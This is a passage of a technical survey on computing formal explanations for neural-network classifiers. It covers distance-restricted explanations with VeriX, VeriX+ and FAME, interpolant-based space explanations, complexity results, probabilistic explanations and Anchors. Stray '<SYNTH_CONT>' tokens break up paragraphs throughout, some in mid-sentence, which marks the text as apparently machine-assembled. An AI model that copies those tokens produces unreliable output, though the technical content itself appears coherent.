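Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that he had seen no improvement in computing plain abductive explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. An explanation is plain if its guarantee covers every value the free features can take. The two speed-ups above apply to plain explanations, so his remark is too strong if it is about running time. It is more convincing if it is about the size of network the methods can handle. If each additional ReLU doubled the running time, an 89% reduction would allow about three more ReLUs in the same time. Real solvers usually do better than this worst case, but networks for images have thousands of ReLUs or more.

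Plain explanations are hard to compute partly because free features can vary so widely. Each free feature widens the range of inputs to the ReLUs, so fewer ReLUs are known in advance to be active or inactive, and the bounds become looser. The hardest queries therefore come after we have freed most of the features, when the explanation is becoming short enough to be useful.

A solver can fail even on a small network. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2021), Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues encoded a whole network with just 32 hidden units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They asked a solver for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when all other pixels are 0, and it found an answer for only 41 of 100 images. This problem differs from finding an abductive explanation because the other pixels had only one possible value,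 but the solver also had to minimize the number of pixels in the set.

Their remedy, first released in 2020, was to give the solver only the first layer. They used Integrated Gradients to find the first-layer neurons that contribute most to the prediction. The solver then looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps these neurons active, which requires only linear constraints and a yes/no variable for each pixel. This worked on Inception-v1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the selected regions covered an average of 17% of the image. But the constraints leave out the later layers, so the result doesn't prove anything about the predicted class, which might change even when the other pixels are set to 0.

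### Explanations within a distance

More recent work encodes or bounds the whole network but asks for less. A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the class only for inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input $v$. In the earlier notation, a set of features $S$ is sufficient within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb F:\quad \Big(\|x - v\| \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

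Most work on neural networks measures distance by the largest change in any single feature, so each free feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The guarantee then covers a box, as Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues point out in their survey, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. With Euclidean distance, it covers a ball.

We can test sufficiency within $\varepsilon$ using existing robustness verifiers, which check whether there is an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ of the original input. A set $S$ is sufficient within $\varepsilon$ exactly when no such example changes only features outside $S$. So we run the verifier with the features in $S$ fixed and the others free to vary within $\varepsilon$. It returns "proved", "counterexample found" or "undecided".

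Allowing only small changes to the input also makes each query easier. In the network with the score $1.2 - |2b-1|$, suppose that $b$ is 0.8 and can change by at most 0.1. The first ReLU then has an input between 0.4 and 0.8, so it is always active. The second has an input between −0.8 and −0.4, so it is always inactive. The network is therefore linear throughout the region.

The threshold unit $2a + b + c - 2.5$ has a margin of 1.5 at (1,1,1). If each input can be any number between 0 and 1 but can change by at most 0.6, freeing $a$ can lower the score by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and freeing $b$ or $c$ can lower it by 0.6. We can free a group of features as long as these costs add up to less than the margin:

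- If we free $a$ first, we have 0.3 of the margin left, which is not enough for $b$ or $c$. The explanation is $\{b, c\}$.
- If we free $b$ and $c$ first, we also have 0.3 left, which is not enough for $a$. The explanation is $\{a\}$.

So the order in which we test the features decides whether the explanation has one feature or two. We also can't test the features separately and combine the results. Freeing either $a$ or $b$ alone can't change the class, but freeing both can lower the score by up to 1.8 and change the class.

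| Largest change | Costs of freeing $a$, $b$, $c$ | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ |

If each feature can change by at most 0.3, changing all three lowers the score by at most 1.2, which is too little to make the prediction negative. We therefore don't have to fix any feature, so the explanation is empty and the unit is robust within this distance. If features can change by up to 1, they can take any of their values, so the explanations are the same as with no limit on the changes. At 0.6, the pairs $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ are contrastive explanations, since changing either pair can make the prediction negative.

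### VeriX and VeriX+

*VeriX* (2022), by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, computes distance-restricted explanations with the deletion algorithm and a verifier. It tests the least sensitive features first, measuring sensitivity by how much the network's confidence changes when a single feature is set to 0 or reversed (from $x_i$ to $1 - x_i$).

This ordering ignores $\varepsilon$. Setting a pixel to 0 has no effect if the pixel is already black, although brightening it slightly might matter. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, that takes $\varepsilon$ into account. It lets one feature at a time vary by up to $\varepsilon$ and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tests the features with the highest lower bounds first, because changing any one of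 them alone can't lower the score much.

For the threshold unit with changes of up to 0.6, the lower bounds are 0.3 for $a$ and 0.9 for each of $b$ and $c$, so VeriX+ would free $b$ and $c$ first and return the shorter explanation, $\{a\}$. This order is still only a heuristic, because it considers each feature alone, while the size of the explanation depends on which features we can free together.

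The order of the features affects only the explanation's size and the running time. The verifier checks each step, so a bad order makes the explanation longer but never false. Attribution scores are therefore safe to use for ordering, and Kolárik and colleagues mention SHAP and LIME as options.

Testing the features one by one takes 784 queries for an MNIST image. VeriX+ usually needs fewer because it tests them in batches:

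1. Split the remaining features into two halves, keeping their order.
2. Ask the verifier whether we can free the whole first half, together with everything freed so far. If so, free it. If not, apply the same procedure to that half.
3. Do the same with the second half.

Testing features in batches returns the same explanation as testing them one at a time in the same order. It saves the most queries when the explanation is short. If every feature is irrelevant, two queries are enough. If exactly one of 1,024 features has to stay fixed, the procedure finds it with at most 29 queries. But if all 1,024 have to stay fixed, it takes 1,535 queries, about one and a half times as many as testing them one at a time.

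VeriX+ saves more time by comparing the predicted class with its strongest rivals first, since they are the most likely to overtake it. Once the verifier finds a counterexample for one rival, it doesn't need to check the others. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets of constraints. It tends to give smaller explanations than the batch method but takes longer. Their improvements reduced the size of explanations by 38% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and the time needed to compute them by 90% on MNIST.

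Counterexamples can save queries too. A feature that can change the class on its own is necessary, so we can keep it without further tests. If changing two features together can change the class, we can keep one of them as soon as we free the other. Kolárik and colleagues also describe a shortcut that holds the free features at their values from an earlier counterexample and checks whether changing one more feature leads to a different class. This often works because inputs that get a different class tend to lie close together. It also searches a much smaller region than a full query.

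### When the verifier runs out of time

On a large network, many queries end without an answer. VeriX+ then keeps the feature being tested fixed, which is safe because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee. But the explanation may no longer be minimal, and it can become very long. According to De Palma and colleagues, minimal distance-restricted explanations are hard to compute except on networks with tens of ReLUs or few inputs. For a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the explanation they could compute for one MNIST digit covered a large part of the image.

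One proposed method sorts the features into three groups: those the verifier proved safe to vary, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Undecided features stay free in later queries, which enlarges the region the verifier searches and makes counterexamples easier to find.

The paper's example is a small network for breast cancer data with nine features, each of which can change by up to 0.6. The usual method frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on 7 and 9, and frees 8. The explanation is $\{6, 7, 9\}$, and the user can't tell which of the three have to stay fixed. The new method marks feature 7 as undecided and lets it keep varying, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9. The result is $\{6, 8, 9\}$ with counterexamples and $\{7\}$ undecided.

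The new explanation has four features instead of three. It isn't minimal in the usual sense, because the first run proved that we can free feature 8 if we fix features 6, 7 and 9. The counterexample for feature 8 may depend on changing feature 7 as well. We gain a shorter list of features backed by an actual change of class. On the MNIST digit, these pixels covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognizable change from one digit to another. If the verifier decides every query, no features are undecided and the method gives an ordinary minimal explanation.

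De Palma and colleagues also make the queries faster. Successive queries are nearly the same, so their algorithm reuses the splits from earlier proofs instead of starting branch-and-bound again. It switches between testing features in batches and one at a time, and restricts the space it searches for counterexamples. They report finding counterexamples for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs.

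Another way to reduce the computation is to verify a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), which *FAME* cites as a complementary approach, builds a reduced network such that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. A set that can't be proved sufficient for the reduced network may still be sufficient for the original, so when the reduced network is too coarse for the proof, the method refines it by adding detail.

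### Freeing many features with one bound

*FAME* tries to avoid choosing an order altogether. It computes linear bounds for the network and uses them to free a whole batch of features at once. For each rival class $i$, the bounds give a linear function that the rival's lead over the predicted class $c$ never exceeds in the region:

$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i \cdot x' + w^i.$$

At the original input $x$, the right-hand side has the value $\bar b^i = W^i \cdot x + w^i$. If this is negative, $-\bar b^i$ is the budget, meaning how much the rival can gain before the bound allows it to overtake the predicted class. When each feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the most that feature $j$ can contribute to this gain is

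$$c_{i,j} = \varepsilon\,|W^i_j|.$$

The worst case for a set of features $A$ is then the sum of their contributions, which gives the batch certificate:

$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \ne c}\Big(\bar b^i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j}\Big).$$

If $\Phi(A) \le 0$, no other class can score higher than the predicted class while only features in $A$ change, so we can free all of them together. Ruling out ties as well requires $\Phi(A) < 0$. The threshold unit is linear, so its bound is exact. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the budget is the margin of 1.5, and the contributions of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The certificate is −0.3 for $\{b,c\}$, which we can free, and 0.3 for $\{a,b\}$, which we can't.

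These contributions are themselves a feature attribution, with one score per feature for each rival class. They also come with a proved rule about other inputs. If the scores of a group of features add up to no more than the budget, changing those features by up to $\varepsilon$ can't put that rival ahead. For the threshold unit, the converse of the corresponding Integrated Gradients rule also held. For a nonlinear network, the class may or may not change when the sum exceeds the budget, because the bound may be loose.

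For example, add a feature $d$ between 0 and 1 to the earlier network, so that the score is

$$1.2 - |2b - 1| - 0.5\,(1 - d),$$

and let both features take any of their values. At $b = ½$ and $d = 1$, the score is 1.2. The linear bound on the two ReLUs shows that the score is always at least $0.2 - 0.5\,(1-d)$. So the budget is 0.2, and the contributions are 0 for $b$ and 0.5 for $d$. The certificate correctly frees $b$. But a contribution of 0 doesn't mean that $b$ has no effect, since moving it to 0 lowers the score by 1. The bound has already subtracted this loss from the budget. And the certificate doesn't free $d$, although changing $d$ alone never lowers the score below 0.7.

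Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such scores, because they aren't complete. Their sum is part of a bound that holds throughout a region. The user also needs the budget, just as the rule for the threshold unit needed the margin.

### Choosing the batch and tightening the bounds

With only one rival class, we can easily find the largest possible batch by sorting the features by contribution and freeing the smallest first, until the next one would exceed the budget. With more rivals, a feature can have a small contribution for one and a large contribution for another, so finding the largest batch becomes a knapsack problem with several weight limits, which is NP-hard. *FAME* uses a greedy rule instead. It divides each feature's contribution for each rival by that rival's budget, then picks the feature whose largest share is smallest.

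Its example has two rivals with budgets of 10 and 20:

| Feature | Contribution to rival 1 | Contribution to rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The greedy rule frees feature 3 first and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, so feature 2 stays fixed.

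The main difficulty is that linear bounds are loose when all the features vary at once. In the worst case $\bar b^i$ is positive, so there is no budget and we can't free anything. *FAME* therefore computes the bounds for a smaller region, in which at most $m$ features may change. For example, if a neuron adds up 784 pixels with a weight of 1 each, and each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the neuron's input can move by up to 39.2 when all the pixels can change, but by only 0.5 when at most ten can. This makes the bounds on everything after the neuron much tighter. The certificate remains valid for a batch of at most $m$ features, because changing only those features never leaves the smaller region.

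The method tries every value of $m$, frees the largest batch it finds, and recomputes the bounds for a region in which the freed features vary along with up to $m$ others. It repeats this until it can't free another batch, then tests the remaining features one at a time. In the example with $b$ and $d$, if $b$ is still fixed, testing $d$ alone would settle both ReLUs and show that $d$ is safe to free.

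At this point, linear bounds can't free any other single feature, but an exact verifier might. An optional second phase looks for such features. For each feature still fixed, it first searches for a counterexample that appears when we free that feature too. If it finds one, the feature has to stay fixed. These searches are independent, so we can run them in parallel. VeriX+ then tests the undecided features with Marabou, an exact verifier, to make the explanation minimal.

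### How large and how fast

*FAME* compares the method with VeriX+ on four small networks, one fully connected (FC) and one convolutional (CNN) for each of two datasets, MNIST and the ten most common classes of GTSRB. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and could change by at most 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The experiments used 100 images per dataset and ran on an Apple M2 Pro processor with 16 GB of memory. The results are averages over only the images on which the network was not robust, because a robust prediction has an empty explanation.

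| Network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME*, linear bounds only | *FAME*, with exact pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.2 features, 13.9 s | 225.1 features, 8.8 s | 224.4 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.8 features, 56.7 s | 122.1 features, 5.6 s | 113.5 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.4 features, 56.2 s | 332.7 features, 5.3 s | 332.7 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.3 features, 185.0 s | 322.4 features, 7.4 s | 322.4 features, 138.1 s |

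On GTSRB-CNN, linear bounds alone gave a smaller explanation than VeriX+ in a twenty-fifth of the time. That explanation is guaranteed to be sufficient but not guaranteed to be minimal. Adding the exact pass raised the time to a quarter of VeriX+'s and removed no further features on average. The exact pass helped most on MNIST-CNN, where it removed about nine of 122 features. On these networks, linear bounds accounted for nearly all the features removed.

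On GTSRB-FC, the final explanation is about 6% larger than the one from VeriX+, although the paper reports that its explanations are consistently smaller. Both explanations can be minimal, because the greedy batches led to a different one, just as freeing $a$ first led to $\{b,c\}$ in the threshold unit. The greedy rule had little effect on size. When an exact solver chose the batches instead, the average explanation size differed by fewer than five features, and computing the explanations took up to 2.4 times as long.

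The explanations are still long. On MNIST-FC, guaranteeing the class requires fixing 224 of the 784 pixels, even though each of the others can change by at most 0.05.

An appendix reports a test of the method on ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with a few thousand ReLUs. Each of the 1,024 pixels, with its three colour values, counts as one feature, and each colour value can change by up to 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of batch freeing freed only 5.5 pixels on average because the bounds were so loose. Repeated refinement raised this to 476 pixels, or 46% of the image, and took about 32 minutes per image on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

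The appendix, however, gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full pipeline. The final step can only free more pixels, so the two figures can't come from the same runs. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. An explanation would fix 548 pixels by the first figure and 783 by the second. *FAME* presents these as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, to its authors' knowledge. De Palma and colleagues had already computed explanations for a much larger convolutional network in December 2025, though with many undecided features.

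### Regions instead of lists of features

Inflated explanations allow each feature a set of values instead of a single one. Kolárik and colleagues describe an even more general kind, the space explanation, which is any condition on the input that guarantees the class. It can therefore describe a region of any shape.

Their example is a network with three inputs between 0 and 4. It computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

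and predicts the first class when $h_1 \ge 4h_2$. The input (1,1,3) belongs to the first class. There are several ways to explain this:

| Explanation | Shape | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$ | line | 0 |
| $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_3 \ge 3$ | box | 19% |
| $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$ | prism | 50% |

All three explanations guarantee the class for the same reason. If $x_1 + x_3$ is at least 4, then $x_2$ can't exceed that sum, so $h_2$ is 0. Only the last explanation states this condition directly. Separate intervals can't, because the condition is on the sum of two features.

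Space explanations come from the proof that no counterexample exists. The solver starts with two contradictory groups of constraints, one that fixes the input at $v$ and one that describes the network and requires a class other than the predicted one. The explanation is a Craig interpolant, a condition that follows from the first group, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both, which here are the input features. It therefore holds at $v$, and every input that meets it gets the predicted class.

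For the threshold unit at (1,1,1), the first group requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be at least 1, and the second requires $2a + b + c$ to be at most 2.5. The solver can prove the contradiction by adding the first three inequalities with weights 2, 1 and 1, which gives $2a + b + c \ge 4$. This sum is an interpolant, but when the inputs can't exceed 1, it describes the smallest possible region, which is useless because it contains only (1,1,1). We can get the largest possible region from the same proof by negating the constraint for the negative class. That gives $2a + b + c > 2.5$, which describes every input that the unit classifies as positive.

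For a network with many ReLUs, the proof has many cases, and the region becomes a combination of many linear inequalities. Such a formula can cover far more inputs than a list of features, but people may find it hard to read. Kolárik and colleagues' tool, SpEXplAIn, lets the user choose between stronger and weaker interpolants, limit the size of the formula, and keep some features fixed while generalizing only the others. Solvers can also report which of the fixed feature values the proof used, which takes less computation. These values form a sufficient set, but some of them may be unnecessary, and removing those takes more solver work.

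## How hard is the computation, and what does a probabilistic guarantee save?

Exact verifiers run out of time on large networks, and better engineering can only raise the network size at which this happens. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that questions about sufficient sets are hard for any algorithm, under a standard but unproven assumption of computer science. They compare multilayer networks with decision trees and perceptrons (linear threshold models such as the threshold unit), all with yes/no features.

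### Five classes of problems

Complexity classes sort problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains yes/no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that we can check in polynomial time. One example is "Can changing these features change the class?", because a single changed input proves that the answer is yes.
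- coNP contains yes/no questions for which a "no" has such a proof. "Is this set sufficient?" belongs here, because a single counterexample proves that it isn't.
- $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions that would be in NP if we could get answers to NP questions for free. An example is "Is there a sufficient set of at most ten features?" Even if someone hands us the right set, we still have to confirm that it has no counterexample.
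- #P contains counting problems, such as "How many of the inputs that match this set get the class 1?"

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and that $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder than NP, but nobody has proved either claim.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
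|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is a minimal sufficient set? | P | P | at most one check per feature |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | P | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many matching inputs get the class 1? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

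Barceló and colleagues don't cover minimal sets. The second row follows from the deletion algorithm, which checks each feature once.

### Why the cost rises

For a perceptron, we can check whether a set of features is sufficient with one calculation, by giving each free feature the value that is worst for the predicted class. We can find a smallest sufficient set almost as easily. For a positive prediction, a feature's importance is its weight if the feature is 1 and minus its weight if it is 0. If any set of $k$ features is sufficient, the $k$ most important ones are too. In the threshold unit at (1,1,1), the importances of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, 1 and 1, so we fix $a$ and either $b$ or $c$, which gives one of the unit's two abductive explanations.

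Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is hard for neural networks because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs that are 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Suppose we build a network from a formula and explain an input that makes the formula true. The empty set is then sufficient exactly when every input makes the formula true, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues' hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

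Finding a minimal sufficient set of features is at least as hard as checking whether a given set is sufficient. If we fix the features in the given set as constants in the network, the set is sufficient exactly when the resulting network has an empty minimal explanation.

Finding a smallest set is harder because one pass of deletion may miss it, and there are too many candidates to try them all. With 100 features, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. The search can be hard even when each check is easy, as with decision trees and monotone networks. In a monotone network, raising an input never lowers the score, so we can check a set for a positive prediction by running the network once with every free feature at 0. But *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* cites a proof by Ordyniak and colleagues that finding a smallest set is W[2]-hard in its size, so the exponent in the running time probably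 has to grow with the size of the set.

These theorems are about the worst case. Marques-Silva argued in 2024 that people too often take them to mean a problem is infeasible in practice. His example is the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which takes exponential time in the worst case but hardly ever does on real problems. For a particular trained network, measured run times are a better guide to feasibility than the complexity class.

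### Allowing some exceptions

A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability $p$. If $z$ is a random input from a stated distribution, the condition on a set $S$ is

$$\Pr\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(v) \;\big|\; z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big] \ge p.$$

With yes/no features that are all equally likely to be 0 or 1, $p = 1$ gives the weak abductive explanations again.

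*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) recommends this weaker condition for images. Altering a small patch of an image can often change its class, so a set of pixels that rules out every such change has to cover much of the image, even when the object is small.

Allowing exceptions can make explanations much shorter. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), even for linear models and $p = 0.999999$, a set that meets the probabilistic guarantee can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest fully sufficient one. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes/no features, all equal to 1 at the input we explain. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model answers "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. To guarantee a "yes", we have to fix the first feature and 250 others.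 But if we fix only the first and toss a coin for each of the rest, about 500 of them will be 1. The chance that fewer than 250 will be 1 is below one in $10^{50}$, so fixing the first feature alone is enough for $p = 0.999999$.

This probability depends heavily on the distribution. If each of the other features is 1 with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, only about 100 of them will be 1, and the one-feature explanation will almost always fail because the answer will be "no". The set of 251 features still guarantees a "yes".

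More realistic distributions can hide which feature a classifier uses. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a faulty boat classifier that actually recognizes water. If we fix the boat's pixels and fill in the rest from realistic photographs, the boat will always be on water, so the prediction will stay the same and the boat will look like the reason for it. If we fill in the rest without regard to what usually surrounds a boat, the prediction stays the same only when we fix the water.

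### Why deletion no longer works

The deletion algorithm relies on sufficient sets being monotone, but probabilistic explanations are not monotone. An example is the function "not $x_1$, or $x_2$" at the input (1,1), where its output is 1, with all four inputs equally likely.

| Fixed at 1 | Inputs that match | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 |
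| $x_2$ | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | (1,1) | 1 |

Fixing $x_1$ lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because it rules out the two inputs for which the output is 1 regardless of $x_2$. Suppose we require $p = 3/4$ and test $x_2$ first. Freeing it would leave only $x_1$ fixed and lower the probability to 1/2, so we keep $x_2$ fixed. We can then free $x_1$, and the algorithm returns $\{x_2\}$. This set isn't minimal, since the empty set also reaches 3/4.

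A second pass would fix the problem here, but not in general. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a counterexample with three features, where the output is 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1. At (1,1,1), the output stays 1 with probability 1 if all three features are fixed, 1/2 if one or two are fixed, and 5/8 if none are fixed. If we require a probability of at least 5/8, the algorithm can't free any single feature, so it returns all three, even though fixing none would be enough.

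Real classifiers can behave like this too. In Wäldchen and colleagues' example, a network classifies a photograph of a cat and a dog as "cat". If we have already fixed the cat's pixels, fixing the dog's pixels as well makes "cat" less likely.

When a yes/no classifier predicts 1, this probability is also the payoff SHAP uses. Because the probability is not monotone, a relevant feature can get a SHAP score of 0.

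If each check is exact, deletion still returns a set that meets the required probability, but the set may not be minimal. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal probabilistic explanation for every decision tree and every required probability. Finding a minimal abductive explanation of a decision tree is easy, so allowing exceptions makes the problem harder. Arenas and colleagues also identify easier cases, including monotone decision trees. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead relaxes the definition of a probabilistic explanation so that finding a minimal set for a decision tree takes only polynomial time.

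### Sampling makes the check easier but not the search

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a probabilistic explanation of at most $k$ features exists is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete. PP contains problems such as deciding whether a classifier assigns class 1 to more than half of all inputs. Even if we guess the right set of features, we still have to solve a problem like this to confirm it. Their proof is for logical circuits, and the result carries over to ReLU networks because they can simulate these circuits.

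The exact check is hard because the true probability may be extremely close to $p$. In practice, we rarely care whether it is 0.95 or 0.9499. If we only need to distinguish sets with a probability of at least 0.95 from those with at most 0.90, we can use sampling, as we do for stability rates. About 3,700 random inputs give the right answer with 99% confidence.

Finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of $d$, so this result leaves little room for improvement.

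In the proof, choosing features corresponds to choosing a truth assignment. Suppose we want to know whether some assignment makes a ten-variable formula true, and we require $p = 0.99$.

1. Replace each variable in the formula by "all ten of these features are 1". At the input we explain, every feature is 1.
2. If we fix all ten features, the variable is true. If we leave them free, it is false with a probability of more than 99.9%.
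3. Add 10,001 further features, and let the output be 1 if the formula is true or if all the further features are 1.

If some assignment makes the formula true, we fix the features of the variables it sets to true. There are at most 100 of these, and fixing them keeps the output at 1 with a probability of at least 99%. If no assignment makes the formula true, we have to fix all 10,001 further features, because leaving even one free reduces the probability to a half. If an algorithm could find the smallest size to within a factor of 100, we could therefore use it to determine whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

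Sampling therefore replaces a proof about every matching input with runs of the network on a sample of them, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the size of the network. But sampling doesn't make it easier to find a small set in the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that practical guarantees are infeasible for networks that can represent arbitrary logical functions, unless we find restrictions that reflect the structure of real data.

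### Averaging over inputs

Some of these problems become easier when the explanation covers a model's general behaviour instead of one prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes sufficient and contrastive explanations in a common framework, where a value function $v$ gives every set of features a number between 0 and 1 and the task is to find a small set $S$ with $v(S) \ge p$. For sufficient sets, $v(S)$ is the probability that the class stays the same when we fix $S$ and vary the rest. For contrastive sets, it is the probability that the class changes when we vary $S$ and fix the rest.

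Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary definition of a sufficient set. An ordinary contrastive explanation needs only one input with a different class, so any probability above 0 is enough, although the paper uses $p = 1$ for both definitions.

Both value functions have a local version for a single input and a global version, which is the average of the local values over all inputs. For "not $x_1$, or $x_2$" with uniform inputs, the values are:

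| Set | Class stays if we fix it, at (1,1) | Class stays if we fix it, average | Class changes if we vary it, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The local values fall when we fix $x_1$, but Bassan and colleagues prove that the global ones never fall as the set grows, for any classifier and any distribution. To see why for two classes, consider all the inputs with the same values on $S$, and let $q$ be the fraction of them with class 1. Two random inputs from this group have the same class with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This probability is a convex function of $q$, so if we split the group by another feature, its average over the smaller groups is at least as high.

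If the features are independent, the global value for contrastive sets is also submodular, which means that adding a feature to a set never raises the value by more than adding it to a subset of that set. In the last column, $x_2$ adds 0.25 to the empty set but only 0.125 to $\{x_1\}$. Under the same assumption, the value for sufficient sets is supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the third column, $x_2$ adds 0.125 to the empty set and 0.25 to $\{x_1\}$.

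Since the global values are monotone, deletion again returns a minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove that if a fixed dataset provides the distribution, deletion takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a minimal local set for a neural network is still NP-hard in this setting.

A greedy algorithm searches for sets close to the smallest size by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that raises the value most. For global contrastive sets, submodularity ensures that the result exceeds the smallest size by at most a factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of data points. For global sufficient sets, the factor also depends on how strongly the features' contributions increase. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains just one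 point. With one point, checking a set takes very few runs of the network, so the difficulty comes from the search.

The guarantees for the greedy algorithm assume independent features, which are rare in real datasets. A global explanation also gives little information about any one person. Fixing $x_1$ keeps the class with a probability of 75% on average, but only 50% at (1,1). A loan applicant needs the figure for her own application, even though an auditor might want the average.

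### Anchors

Anchors, which are rules with a stated precision, are the best-known probabilistic explanations for single predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced them in 2018. Their method draws random inputs from a distribution of perturbed versions of the original and looks for the anchor that covers the most of these inputs. If the rules fix feature values and the distribution is uniform over yes/no features, this is the same as looking for the smallest set of features to fix. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their hardness results also apply to many perturbation distributions.

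The Anchor tool builds a rule by adding conditions and estimates the rule's precision by running the model on perturbed inputs that satisfy it. It stops when the samples show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the precision is high enough. This provides a statistical guarantee that most perturbed inputs matching the rule get the same class. It doesn't guarantee that all of them do, or that the precision is equally high for real applicants.

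A rule can have exceptions even if none appear in the sample. If 1,000 random inputs all get the same class, we can be 95% confident that the precision is at least 99.7%. A rule with one exception in every 1,000 inputs would pass this test about 37% of the time. A search that adds conditions one at a time can also go wrong, because a condition can lower the precision at first. In the three-feature example of Arenas and colleagues, the precision drops from 5/8 to 1/2 and rises to 1 only when the rule includes all three features.

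When the model is small enough to encode as constraints, a solver can look for an input that satisfies an anchor but gets a different class. Marques-Silva (2026) notes that since 2019 researchers have reported critical flaws in explanation methods that lack formal guarantees. In Ignatiev's example from 2020, a toad satisfied the anchor for a pit viper but got a different class.

### Explanations from a sample of the model's behaviour

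Sample-based explanations apply the logical definition to a list of inputs, such as the training data, and the model's predictions for them. A set of features is sufficient on the sample if every listed input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same class. This requires no access to the model itself. Monotonicity holds again, so deleting features one at a time finds a minimal set with one pass through the list per feature.

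Suppose we know the threshold unit's predictions for only four inputs:

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |

For the first input, $\{a\}$ is sufficient on the sample, because every listed input with $a = 1$ is positive. But the unit classifies (1,0,0), which isn't on the list, as negative. The guarantee is therefore certain only for inputs in the sample.

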